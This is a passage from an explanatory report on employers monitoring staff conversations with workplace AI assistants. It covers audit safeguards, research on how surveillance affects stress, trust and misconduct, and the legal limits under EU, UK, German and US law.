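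The system should log every search of AI conversations, including who ran it, which account and period it covered, what they opened and which case it concerned. Microsoft's insider-risk software records administrators' actions, including when one views a user's activity. Each investigator needs a separate login, and investigators must not be able to edit the log. Someone else has to review it, and could pick a few searches at random each month and ask for the reason behind each. Access to the log also needs to be limited because it shows which employees are under suspicion.

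Before the company decides anything, it should show the employee the actual prompts and file records and let them explain. An anomaly score isn't enough, because it doesn't tell the employee which actions to explain. The sales representative may have sent the summary to a private address because a customer's system rejected her work email. She may know which colleague can confirm this, while an investigator would have to guess. If there is a real risk that someone will destroy evidence, the company can preserve the relevant records before talking to her.

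**Deletion after a false alarm.** If the explanation holds, the company should delete the copied conversations and the link between her name and the alert. Otherwise, a second false alarm may look more serious because of the first. She should have time to complain before the records are deleted, since she may need them to prove that an investigator acted improperly. The company can keep an anonymous entry recording which rule matched and why the alert was wrong, because it needs these entries to measure the detector's false-positive rate. A small company may have to leave out the department and date to keep the entries anonymous.

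An auditor from outside the company should check a random sample of closed cases as well as those that led to discipline. The sample should include requests that the approver refused and searches that never became cases. The auditor can also create a fictional employee, raise an alert about him and check whether an analyst can find his name without approval. For aggregate reports, the auditor should try to identify volunteers from the published results, using what a colleague would know.

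The auditor could then tell staff how many people the company unmasked that year and how many of them had done nothing wrong. If the company unmasked 40 people and confirmed misuse by two, employees would have good reason to ask for a stricter test before it unmasks anyone else. In a very small company, even those totals might identify someone, so the auditor could combine several years or report to an employee representative in confidence.

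## What does monitoring do to trust and behaviour at work?

Employees respond to the monitoring they believe is happening, even when rules about who may read a conversation limit what their employer learns. Research on older kinds of electronic monitoring, such as call recording and activity tracking, suggests that being monitored makes people slightly less satisfied and more stressed on average without improving their work, though monitoring can reduce theft. Very little of this research concerns AI assistants, so it offers little evidence of how people change what they type when they think an investigator may read it.

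### Stress, satisfaction and performance

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies to estimate an average effect. It pools 70 samples and reports the results as correlations (*r*), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| Outcome | Samples | Average *r* with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
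|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberate slacking | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These averages are small. Monitoring is associated with only about 1% of the variation in stress between people, a figure found by squaring the correlation. But the effect varies widely between settings. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation with stress has a standard deviation of 0.18 across studies. If the effects follow a bell curve, the correlation falls between −0.07 and 0.29 in about two-thirds of settings, so monitoring may cause real strain in some offices but not in others.

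Monitoring was uncorrelated with stress on average in laboratory studies (*r* = 0.00), while in field studies the correlation was 0.16. People in a laboratory have little at stake: in one experiment, undergraduates spent five minutes putting wooden pegs in a box. Field studies are more realistic, but nearly all compare existing workplaces or ask employees how closely their employer watches them. Part of the correlation may therefore arise because employers monitor stressful jobs, such as call-centre work, more closely.

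Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, reported that organisations that monitor more openly and less invasively can expect their workers to have more positive attitudes. The version they published in 2023 covered 94 samples and about 23,000 people. Its averages for performance (−0.01) and stress (0.11) match those of Siegel and colleagues, though the two teams probably drew on many of the same studies.

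A newer experiment also found no average gain in performance from surveillance. Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, randomly chose which workers in an online labour market to put under surveillance. They also varied whether workers were given a reason for the decision, one that referred to their earlier productivity. Workers produced less when surveillance started or stopped without that explanation.

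The best recent evidence on trust comes from a German bakery chain that reduced its controls on staff. For *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2025) persuaded the company to remove two of its checklists from a randomly chosen half of its stores. According to ECONtribute's *Reducing bureaucracy*, employees had been spending more than five hours a week on checklists and even had to confirm that they had smiled at customers.

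RFBerlin's *When Checklists Backfire* reports on a trial that removed two checklists from some stores. Over ten months, sales in those stores rose by 2.7%, and measurable workplace problems did not increase. Employees' rating of how much management trusted them rose from 5.2 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. Departures fell by 35% among trained staff but rose by 20% among untrained staff, who may have found the lists useful. The chief operations officer announced the change in a message that expressed trust in the workforce, so the trial cannot separate the effect of less control from the effect of the message. Filling in a checklist is also quite different from having software read one's prompts.

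### Can monitoring make people break rules?

The small positive correlation between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour could mean that monitoring provokes misconduct, or that employers monitor more where misconduct is common. Only one of the studies included in that average took place in a laboratory, so the average can't show which explanation is right.

In *Stripped of Agency*, Thiel and his co-authors used an experiment to test whether monitoring makes employees more likely to break rules. *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) explains that they first surveyed more than 100 US employees and found that those who were monitored were more likely to report damaging property, stealing office equipment and ignoring instructions. They then gave another 200 employees a series of tasks and an opportunity to cheat. The half who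 were told they would be working under electronic surveillance cheated more.

The researchers attribute this to monitored people feeling less responsible for their own conduct. In their surveys, monitored participants were more likely to hold whoever was in charge of the surveillance responsible for the participants' own actions. An employee might assume, without quite noticing, that preventing misconduct has become the security team's job.

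Treating people fairly reduced the effect. The researchers varied how respectfully the administrator behaved and whether participants received their promised cash reward. Monitored participants who felt fairly treated cheated less.

The experiment is evidence that monitoring can backfire, but it used short tasks and an unfamiliar supervisor. Cheating on such a task is much less serious than stealing customer data, and the participants had no career at the company to lose. In an interview with BRINK News, Thiel described his subject as workplace monitoring generally, and the experiment does not show whether people would react the same way to a narrow check for fraud.

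### Theft in 392 restaurants

The strongest evidence for monitoring comes from a study of theft-detection software. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied 392 restaurants in five US chains that adopted Restaurant Guard, which searches till records for signs that servers are stealing, for example by pocketing a customer's cash and then cancelling the sale. Each week, the software sent managers a report naming the servers in the most blatant cases.

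Restaurants received the software at different times, depending mainly on where the vendor's installation team was working that week. The researchers could therefore compare changes in restaurants that had just received it with changes over the same period in those that had not, a method called difference-in-differences. This method is weaker than a randomised experiment but much stronger than comparing monitored restaurants with unmonitored ones, because the installation date had little to do with how much theft a restaurant had.

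Identifiable theft fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant. The reduction grew from $7 a week in the first month to $48 in the third. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, about 7%, far more than the theft the software could detect. Servers may have worked harder for tips once stealing became riskier, or they may have stopped other kinds of theft that it did not detect.

Most of the improvement came from the same people changing their behaviour. Servers with a record of theft were more likely to leave than others, but they seldom left within two weeks of a report to management, so dismissals probably explain little of the improvement. Pierce and colleagues also mention an earlier field experiment in call centres, where a higher risk of an audit led some workers to invent fewer donations.

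Honest people benefited too. After the software arrived, servers with no record of theft worked an average of 2.25 more hours a week, perhaps because managers gave them shifts that had previously gone to thieves. Customers gained some protection, since servers had also been stealing by moving items off bills that customers had already paid. Records can also clear an innocent person. If money disappears from a shared till, everyone on the shift is a suspect until someone can trace the transaction.

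Detecting theft with Restaurant Guard was easier than detecting misuse in AI conversations. Theft was common and left till records that servers could hardly explain away, whereas misuse of an AI assistant is rarer and its traces often have an innocent explanation. Employees may also realise that many misusers go undetected, which would weaken the deterrent. But the restaurants reduced theft without reading anyone's private messages, which supports checking business records such as supplier payments.

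### Monitoring by software or by a person

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, found that people objected more when software, rather than a colleague, examined their work to evaluate them, contrary to what employers may assume.

In one experiment, 157 participants met on Zoom to think of ideas for a theme park. Either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them and told them they were not producing enough. Participants then worked alone for five minutes. Those under the supposed AI monitor averaged 6.1 ideas, compared with 8.4 for those under the human one. When asked for feedback, 31% of the AI-monitor group criticised the surveillance, compared with 7% of the human-monitor group.

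The research assistant had delivered messages aloud and left the room between them, while the AI feed had stayed on and delivered its messages as text. Schlund and Zitek removed these differences in another experiment with 117 people. The gap narrowed but remained, at 6.2 ideas against 7.7.

Another experiment asked 814 people to imagine selling by telephone while either an algorithm or a person analysed some of their calls. People expected less autonomy under the algorithm than under a person when the purpose was to evaluate them, but there was no significant difference when it was to help them improve. They also said they would be less inclined to quit if the analysis was meant to help rather than evaluate them, whether an algorithm or a person did it.

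The experiments compared two kinds of monitoring, so they don't show how either compares with none. Participants also knew that the monitor was judging their output, and in the Zoom experiments it repeatedly criticised them. A scan for card numbers that employees notice only when it finds one might cause much less resentment. Still, telling employees that "only software reads your prompts" probably won't reassure those who think the software is scoring them.

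### How far this applies to security monitoring

Most of the research concerns performance monitoring, which measures how much or how well people work. Security monitoring looks for theft, fraud or intrusions. Most employees may never be contacted about it, so in principle it should be less stressful. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a stronger negative correlation with job satisfaction when it came with performance targets (*r* = −0.25) than when it did not (−0.08). Its correlation with stress was 0.27 when the system gave workers feedback and −0.02 when it gave none.

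Those figures come from different groups of studies, so something other than targets or feedback may explain part of the gap. Still, they suggest that an employer could undo much of the advantage of security monitoring by reusing the data for performance reviews.

Security monitoring also has harms that research on performance monitoring may miss. It can lead to an accusation of fraud, which is more serious than a complaint about slow typing. Even employees who are never flagged may take the monitoring as a sign that the company distrusts them. Errors can also be harder to correct when employees don't know what the software recorded. In interviews for *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), one worker described an AI system that analysed her voice during calls and wrongly classified her as angry with customers. A security system could similarly misclassify a badly worded prompt.

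The evidence on performance monitoring therefore gives reason to worry about stress and trust, but it doesn't reliably predict how much harm security monitoring would do. The restaurant study is closer in purpose, though it measured theft and sales rather than stress or employees' trust. An employer that wants to know how much harm monitoring an AI assistant does would have to measure it.

### What people tell an assistant

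An employee's conversation with an assistant may reveal more about her than a till record of a sale would, such as a diagnosis, a quarrel with a manager, a mistake she has not yet reported or an idea she would be embarrassed to show anyone. In a survey of the public, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that many people discussed sensitive topics with ChatGPT despite having reservations about its privacy.

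People may be candid with an AI system partly because they think nobody with power over them is listening. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), five of 15 participants said they felt more comfortable or willing to share because they did not feel observed or evaluated. Workers interviewed by Claude for *The Fabricated Front* (2026) described using AI in ways they hid from their managers and clients. Each study is small or relies on volunteers, but together they suggest that employers who read conversations might lose this candour. An employee who fears that someone will read the conversation may not tell the assistant about a mistake, and so may not get help fixing it.

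#### Do employees censor their prompts?

No published experiment appears to have measured what employees ask a work assistant before and after learning that their employer reads the prompts. The nearest evidence is *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 224 people who used ChatGPT at work. Those with greater privacy concerns used it less often and for fewer kinds of task, especially if their organisation had no policy on generative AI. The survey measured general privacy concern rather than fear of the employer, and it left out anyone too worried to use ChatGPT at all.

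People can become more protective of their workplace data when they learn about another use for it. In an experiment with 971 online participants, described by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, half watched a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of people's work. Those participants became more willing to give up payment to keep their data to themselves. They were reacting to the possibility of being replaced, not investigated, but a company could use the same prompt log to train AI and to investigate employees.

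Many employees already hide their use of AI, though usually for reasons other than monitoring. According to EMARKETER's *AI at work*, 32% of workers in a 2025 survey by the software company Ivanti kept it secret from their employers. Of those, 36% liked having a secret advantage and 27% did not want people to question their abilities. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, found that about three-quarters of US knowledge workers were open about using AI. But in its experiment with nearly 1,000 people, participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a hypothetical colleague for an important project if that colleague disclosed using AI, even when the work was identical. An employee whose manager can browse prompts therefore has a reason to hide her AI use even if she has done nothing wrong.

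#### Do they move to personal accounts?

When an employer forbids AI, some employees keep using it, sometimes on personal devices. Three blind or low-vision software professionals interviewed for *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) said they had used AI on personal laptops rather than their work devices. They were reluctant to lose a tool that helped them keep up with sighted colleagues. In a survey reported in Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*, nearly a third of employees said they would keep using AI even if it was prohibited and they risked discipline.

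A ban restricts employees much more than a monitored assistant does, so these answers may exaggerate the effect of reading prompts. Convenience also explains much of the use of unapproved tools. In a UK survey by Microsoft, 41% of employees said they used unapproved AI tools because they were familiar with them from home, and 28% because their company offered no approved one.

Recent usage data shows that employees use personal AI accounts for work and employer-paid tools for personal matters. Harmonic Security classified about 1.9 million minutes of employees' AI sessions over seven weeks in 2026. According to CIO Influence's *Employees Use Their Personal AI Accounts for Work 64% of the Time*, 64.5% of activity on personal and free accounts was for work, while 45.6% of employees' personal AI activity took place in tools their employers paid for. The exact percentages call for some caution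 because Harmonic sells monitoring software and used a language model to classify the sessions. But if the second figure is even roughly right, many employees still ask private questions in work tools, and an employer that reads the logs will find them.

If monitoring does drive people away, it also makes the detector worse. In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 employees and five misusers, a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate had a precision of about 4%. If 1,000 honest employees and three of the misusers stopped using the sanctioned assistant, the detector would catch 1.6 misusers on average and flag about 90 innocent people, so its precision would fall to under 2%.

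The company would still gain something, because a personal account can't normally search the company's internal files, so the three misusers would have to find the material themselves. But the 1,000 honest employees might start pasting company documents into accounts the company doesn't control, and any who later left would still have those documents.

#### How to test it

An employer could test for self-censorship by randomly assigning departments to one of two sets of monitoring rules. In one group, an automatic scan would check for sensitive data. In the other, the same scan would run, and analysts could also read conversations, with codes in place of users' names, when they had a specific reason. The employer would tell each group accurately what its rules were. Over several months, it would compare how many people in each group used the assistant, how often they visited personal AI sites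 on work devices, and what they said in an anonymous survey about questions they had decided not to ask.

The test would need to be large. Suppose 60% of employees use the assistant each week and the employer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 55%. It would need about 1,530 people in each group by the usual formula, and more if it assigned whole departments, because colleagues influence one another. Topic counts could show whether questions about health or managers became less common, but collecting them would mean analysing the same conversations that people were worried about. The employer could learn of a switch to personal phones only through the survey.

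### What makes monitoring less harmful

Employees often know only part of what their employer records. A manager interviewed for *It's Always a Losing Game* used GPS to track company vehicles without telling the drivers, because she thought knowing about it would make them anxious. Another worker suspected that his employer's monitoring software collected more than the company had disclosed. Secret monitoring may avoid some anxiety at first, but it can't deter people who don't know about it, and employees who find out may imagine the worst.

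Explaining monitoring to workers helps only up to a point, and is a poor substitute for collecting less data. Thiel and colleagues cite a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised acceptance by about 70%. But Siegel and colleagues found no clear difference between studies that gave workers a performance-related reason and those that gave none. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* describes research in which the common justifications did not improve people's opinion of a company's ethics when monitoring was heavy.

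The experiments by Schlund and Zitek suggest that evaluation causes much of the resentment. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) summarises two further studies in which performance fell and misconduct rose when supervisors used monitoring to control people. A security team could promise to use monitoring only to detect misuse, never to show managers the data, and not to count prompts to judge who is working hard. Employees would have more reason to believe this if managers had no technical access to the data.

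Thiel and colleagues recommend giving employees a say in when surveillance is appropriate and access to their own data. This advice is sensible, but their experiment didn't test participation; it varied respect and payment. In the bakery trial, the researchers asked workers and store managers which checklists were useful before the company removed any. The company later restored one that helped staff pass on information between shifts, and permanently dropped another that workers found demeaning. Employees could review an assistant's monitoring rules in the same way, since they know which rules would flag ordinary work. The people most likely to face false alarms, such as translators and night workers, should be among those asked.

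## What does the law let an employer read?

In the United States, a private employer that gives clear notice can usually have software scan every prompt staff send to the work assistant and have analysts read some of the conversations it flags. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the employer must show that the scan is necessary and proportionate, and it needs a stronger reason before anyone reads a conversation. In Germany, it will usually need the works council's agreement too.

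| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning every prompt | Lawful if necessary and proportionate | Similar test, with an easier route for detecting crime | Generally lawful on the company's own systems |
| Reading flagged conversations | Needs a weightier reason | Needs a weightier reason | Generally lawful, but not to spy on organising |
| Telling staff first | Required, with rare exceptions | Required, with rare exceptions | Required by some states |
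| Employees' consent | Seldom valid | Seldom valid | Often the main legal defence |
| Written risk assessment | Very likely required | Very likely required | Required of larger businesses in California for some monitoring |

### The GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person. This includes prompts logged under an employee's account or under a code that the employer can trace back to the employee. Before scanning these prompts, the employer needs one of the GDPR's six legal grounds, called lawful bases.

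Consent is a poor legal basis because employees can't easily refuse a request from the company that pays them. Most employers would rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to identify a genuine interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that employees' interests and rights do not outweigh it. The first requirement is easy to meet because the GDPR's preamble accepts fraud prevention as a legitimate interest.

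The second depends on the alternatives. An employer that wants to stop false supplier invoices could compare suppliers' account numbers with payroll, so it would struggle to justify scanning prompts as well. But checking prompts may be the only practical way to keep customers' card numbers out of web searches. An employer should therefore justify each scanning rule separately.

Proportionality, the third step, depends on the design, including whether the scan discards or archives text that doesn't match. Data about health or union membership needs a second legal ground. The GDPR's list of such grounds doesn't include general fraud prevention, although national law may provide a ground for it. A scan for card numbers can pass over a prompt about depression without recording anything, while a language model set up to look for "disgruntled employees" might well record it.

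The employer must also tell staff what data it collects, why, on what legal basis, who receives the data and how long it will be kept. Because the scan systematically monitors people who depend on the company, the employer will almost certainly have to complete a data protection impact assessment before the scan starts. This is a written analysis of whether the scan is necessary, what risks it poses to employees and how to reduce them. If a high risk remains, the employer must consult the regulator.

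#### A French fine

On 19 December 2024 the French data-protection regulator, the CNIL, fined a small property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring. The company's software counted an employee as inactive after 3 to 15 minutes without typing or moving the mouse, according to Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025). Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work* (2025) adds that the company could deduct pay for inactive time unless the employee justified or made up the time. The software also measured time spent on websites and programs, and took screenshots at intervals that managers chose.

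The CNIL rejected the company's claim to a legitimate interest because the software interfered too much with employees' rights. It also found that the company had not told staff enough and had done no impact assessment. Several people shared one administrator login, which was a separate breach because nobody could trace who had looked at the data. An employer whose investigators share credentials for the AI logs could face the same finding.

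Cameras in the office recorded images and sound continuously, including during breaks, and supervisors could watch live on their phones. The company said the cameras were there to prevent theft, but the CNIL found the recording excessive. A security purpose therefore does not by itself justify constant monitoring.

Secret monitoring is harder still to defend. *Hidden cameras*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of European data-protection regulators, says an employer may hide cameras only in exceptional circumstances and only if it strikes a fair balance between protecting property and protecting privacy. The CNIL fined the Paris department store La Samaritaine €100,000 for hiding cameras in its stockrooms, partly because the store couldn't show that the system was temporary and proportionate, according to Flichy Grangé's *The French Data Privacy Authority (CNIL) imposes a 100 000€ fine* (2025).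 By analogy, a company might be able to defend reading one suspect's prompts for two weeks without warning, but it could hardly defend secretly scanning everyone's prompts all the time.

### The questions in Bărbulescu

*Bărbulescu v. Romania*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2017, is the leading European judgment on reading employees' messages. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the company accused him of using the internet for personal purposes. When he denied it, the company produced a 45-page transcript of his messages to his brother and fiancée, some of them intimate, and then dismissed him.

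The Court held, by eleven votes to six, that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence. An earlier panel of the Court had ruled the other way by six votes to one, according to the European Court of Human Rights' press summary, *Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications* (2017). The final judgment set out six questions for national courts. These questions apply to the AI example as follows.

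1. *Did the employee have notice?* The notice should normally come before monitoring starts and be clear about its nature. Bărbulescu knew that the company banned personal use, but apparently not that it might read his messages. A policy saying only that the assistant is "for business use" would have the same defect. Staff need to know that software scans every prompt and that analysts may read some.
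2. *How extensive is the monitoring?* The Court distinguishes the flow of communications from their content, and considers how much the employer monitors, for how long and how many people see the results. A permanent scan of all prompts does badly on coverage and duration. It does better if the software keeps only matches and one analyst sees them.
3. *Are there legitimate reasons?* Reading content needs a weightier justification than monitoring its flow. A Romanian court had mentioned damage to computer systems, legal liability and the loss of trade secrets, but the Strasbourg judges called these reasons theoretical because nobody suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to any of them. A general worry about insiders might support a narrow scan. It would be a weak reason to open one person's conversations.
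4. *Would something less intrusive work?* Bărbulescu's employer had charts comparing his internet use with his colleagues', and showed them to him fifty minutes before producing the transcript. An employer with AI logs could likewise start with the metadata.
5. *What are the consequences, and did the employer use the results for the declared aim?* Bărbulescu lost his job. If a company says that its scan protects customer data and then disciplines someone for planning a holiday with the assistant, it has used the results for something else.
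6. *Are there adequate safeguards?* In particular, the employer should not be able to reach content unless it has warned the employee of that possibility. Staged access, with names hidden until late in the process, would help here.

An employee must also be able to ask a court to apply these questions. The questions bind the Court's 46 member states, including the United Kingdom and every EU country, but don't bind companies directly. Romania had to pay Bărbulescu €1,365 in costs but no damages.

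#### Metadata needs a reason too

The European Court of Human Rights applied the same questions to metadata in *Case of Guyvan v. Ukraine* (2025). A company suspected that Petro Guyvan had been abroad on days when its register showed him at work, so it asked the phone operator for 13 months of roaming records from his work phone. The records showed the time and length of each call, the country and the other number, but not what was said.

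The Ukrainian courts decided that none of this was personal data, but the Strasbourg judges unanimously disagreed. The company was entitled to obtain call records to divide up the bill, but it had requested these for an unrelated purpose and had also collected phone numbers it didn't need. The judges found a violation because no Ukrainian court had properly considered whether the check was justified. They did not decide that question themselves.

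An employer that searches metadata first therefore still needs a stated purpose and a limit on what it collects.

### Works councils in Germany

Employees in any German workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council to represent them within the company. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer with a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing or using technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long interpreted "designed to" as "capable of", whatever the employer intends. An AI assistant that records which employee opened which file would normally meet that test.

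If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. The council can therefore delay a monitoring system and change its terms, but it can't block the system permanently. It may also hire an outside expert at the employer's cost when it has to assess AI. A typical agreement might list the scanning rules, specify who may read a conversation, and ban using the data in performance reviews.

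In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a German case about personnel software, that agreements between employers and works councils must meet the GDPR's ordinary standards, including necessity. An excessive scan therefore remains unlawful even if the works council agrees to it.

In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT through personal accounts. The employer could not see what staff typed, so it could not use ChatGPT to monitor them. If a company replaces those accounts with a sanctioned assistant, it gets logs of that use and must therefore negotiate with the works council.

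German law also allows an employer to investigate an individual to uncover a crime only if documented facts point to that particular employee and the search is proportionate. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court ruled on the dismissal of a web developer whose employer had installed software that recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots. The records showed him doing private work on company time. The court refused to let the employer use them because the employer had no concrete suspicion when it began recording, and the dismissal failed. A company that archived everyone's prompts in the hope of finding a fraudster could lose its case for the same reason.

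### When the AI Act treats a detector as high-risk

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for the detection system itself. It classifies as high-risk AI systems intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers, along with systems that make decisions about promotion or dismissal. The Act permits high-risk systems but sets requirements for their accuracy, documentation and human oversight. An employer must also tell the affected workers and their representatives before using one.

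Whether a security tool falls into this category depends on the intended purpose its provider defines. A card-number scan probably doesn't, because it evaluates text rather than people, but software that gives every employee a risk score probably does. A vendor would find it hard to argue that its product protects data and doesn't manage workers if the product shows a ranking of named employees by their behaviour.

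Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation in May, adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's classification. The draft also treats components as one system if they jointly influence a decision about someone. A vendor that intends customers to combine an anomaly score, a prompt scanner and an alert-ranking agent therefore could not avoid a high-risk classification by selling them separately.

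The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but not those that profile people, as most behavioural detectors do. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high-risk AI* describes profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as reliability or behaviour.

These duties have not started yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They will not apply to a detector already in use by then unless its design changes significantly. The European Union's amending text does not affect the GDPR, so an employer still needs a lawful basis and an impact assessment.

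### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its rules on monitoring remain similar to the EU's. Under the ICO's (2023) guidance, an employer must have a clear purpose and a lawful basis for monitoring, use the least intrusive means, and explain the monitoring in a way workers can easily understand. It must also assess the impact of any monitoring likely to pose a high risk to workers' rights, and must generally give workers their own monitoring data if they ask for it.

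The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made three changes that affect the example. Its last data-protection provisions came into force on 19 June 2026, according to Boys and Maughan's *ICO Updates Guidance on the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The ICO's full guidance on monitoring, *Employment practices and data protection*, now carries a notice about the Act.

The Act created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", which includes detecting, investigating and preventing crime. A private employer relying on this basis doesn't have to weigh its interest against the employee's. It must still show that the processing is necessary, so the change helps most when there is evidence of fraud or data theft. The basis doesn't cover ordinary breaches of company rules, and the employer must still inform staff and collect no more data than necessary.

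The Act also relaxed the restrictions on fully automated decisions from 5 February 2026, but employers still need safeguards, as Brightmine's *Data protection* notes. If software suspends an employee without pay, the employee must be able to contest the decision and have a person review it. Decisions based on health data or other especially sensitive information remain more tightly restricted.

Since June 2026, organisations have also had to provide a way to complain about how they use personal data and to acknowledge complaints within 30 days. Someone flagged by mistake can now demand an answer from the employer before going to the regulator.

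### The United States

#### Federal wiretap and storage laws

No general federal law requires a private employer to show that monitoring is necessary or proportionate. The main limits come from the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which has separate rules for messages in transit and messages in storage.

The Wiretap Act bans intercepting the content of messages in transit. It makes an exception when one party consents, and a narrower one for some equipment used in the ordinary course of business. An employer would normally put a notice on the assistant's sign-in page and treat continued use as consent. A vague policy protects the employer less, because an employee can argue that she agreed to network security checks but not to a person reading her conversations.

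The Stored Communications Act bans unauthorised access to stored messages but exempts whoever provides the communications service. In *Fraser v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2003), a federal appeals court let an insurer search an agent's email because the messages were on the insurer's own system. With an AI assistant, a vendor such as OpenAI or Microsoft usually stores the conversations, so the exemption may not cover the employer. The employer can argue that its contract with the vendor and its administrator rights authorise it to read them, but courts have rarely applied the 1986 law to prompts.

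Neither exception gives an employer the right to enter a personal account. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness* (2008), a federal court in New York held that an employer broke the law by using a saved password to read a former employee's private email, even though the employee had accessed the account on a work computer. Reading someone's personal chatbot history with a password left in a work browser would carry the same risk.

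#### State laws

Laws in New York, Connecticut and Delaware specifically require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring. In New York, an employer must notify new employees in writing, obtain their acknowledgement and post the notice where staff can see it. The maximum fine rises from $500 for a first violation to $3,000 for a third. The New York law exempts processes that manage the volume or type of email and internet use, don't target an individual and serve only to maintain or protect the system. That exemption might cover an automatic scan, but it would not cover an analyst reading one person's conversations.

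Connecticut lets an employer skip the notice if it has reasonable grounds to believe that employees are breaking the law and that monitoring may produce evidence. This resembles the European exception for covert monitoring, though without the same proportionality test.

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell staff when they use AI in certain employment decisions, including discipline and dismissal. An employer that used an AI-generated risk score in deciding whether to dismiss someone would probably have to disclose that use.

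California comes closest to the European approach. Since 2023 its consumer privacy law has covered employees of businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $27 million. Employees can ask to see, correct or delete their data, with some exceptions. The business may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate for its stated purpose.

Regulations that took effect in January 2026 also require a risk assessment when a business systematically observes employees and uses automated processing to infer things like their reliability or behaviour. A detector that scores employees from their prompts would probably require one. A business that starts such monitoring now must complete the assessment first, while one that was already monitoring employees this way has until the end of 2027.

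From January 2027, Californian employers will also have to give notice before using automated technology for major employment decisions, and in some cases let people opt out. This applies only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, so the rule may not cover a system if an analyst understands its alert, examines other evidence and can reject its conclusion. Under the EU's draft guidelines, however, having a human reviewer does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

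#### Organising

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, but not supervisors, when they act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. An employer breaks the law if it spies on this activity, and can also break it by giving employees the impression that it is spying. Setting a prompt scanner to flag "union" or "walkout" would clearly risk a violation, as would telling a worker that the company had noticed her questions about a colleague's salary.

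The law is less clear about scans run for another purpose that happen to pick up organising. In 2022 the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, proposed that an employer's monitoring be presumed unlawful if, as a whole, it would tend to deter a reasonable employee from organising. Her successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025. Under a 2019 Board decision, employers can generally forbid staff to use company email for organising, and they may try to extend that rule to AI assistants. But even if a ban on personal use is lawful, an employer can't enforce it only against union supporters.

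### When an employer must keep records

Some employers have to keep messages that privacy law would otherwise encourage them to delete. US securities rules require brokerage firms to keep communications about their business for at least three years and to supervise their staff's correspondence. In August 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced penalties of about $393 million against 26 firms for record-keeping failures, many involving messages on personal phones. EU investment firms must record calls and electronic messages connected with client orders and keep them for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks.

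These rules long predate AI assistants, and it isn't always obvious which prompts they cover. If a broker sends a client an email that the assistant drafted, the firm must keep the email. The rules are much less likely to cover a request to tidy a spreadsheet. A summary of a client call, circulated to the trading desk, falls somewhere in between. A cautious firm may keep everything, but in Europe it would then have to justify keeping the extra data under the GDPR.

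Having to keep a message doesn't entitle an employer to use it for every purpose. The compliance team at a brokerage may have to review a sample of client messages, but that doesn't give the sales manager a reason to browse the same archive. The firm can separate the records it must keep from other prompts and set different deletion dates for them. But if it expects a lawsuit, it may have to stop deleting anything relevant.

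### Whistleblowers who look like thieves

Suppose an accounts clerk believes that her manager takes bribes from a supplier. She asks the assistant for every invoice from that supplier, compares the prices with competitors' and sends the results to her private email address. The sequence recorded for a detector would be much the same as in a data theft. She may well have broken her contract, but depending on the country, the law may still protect her.

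The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers people who report certain breaches of EU law and have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. They aren't liable for how they obtained the information unless obtaining it was a crime in itself, such as hacking. The preamble specifically mentions people who breach their contract by copying documents they may lawfully open or by removing them from the premises. If an employer punishes someone who made a report, it must prove that the report was not the reason. Some national laws also protect reports about breaches of domestic law.

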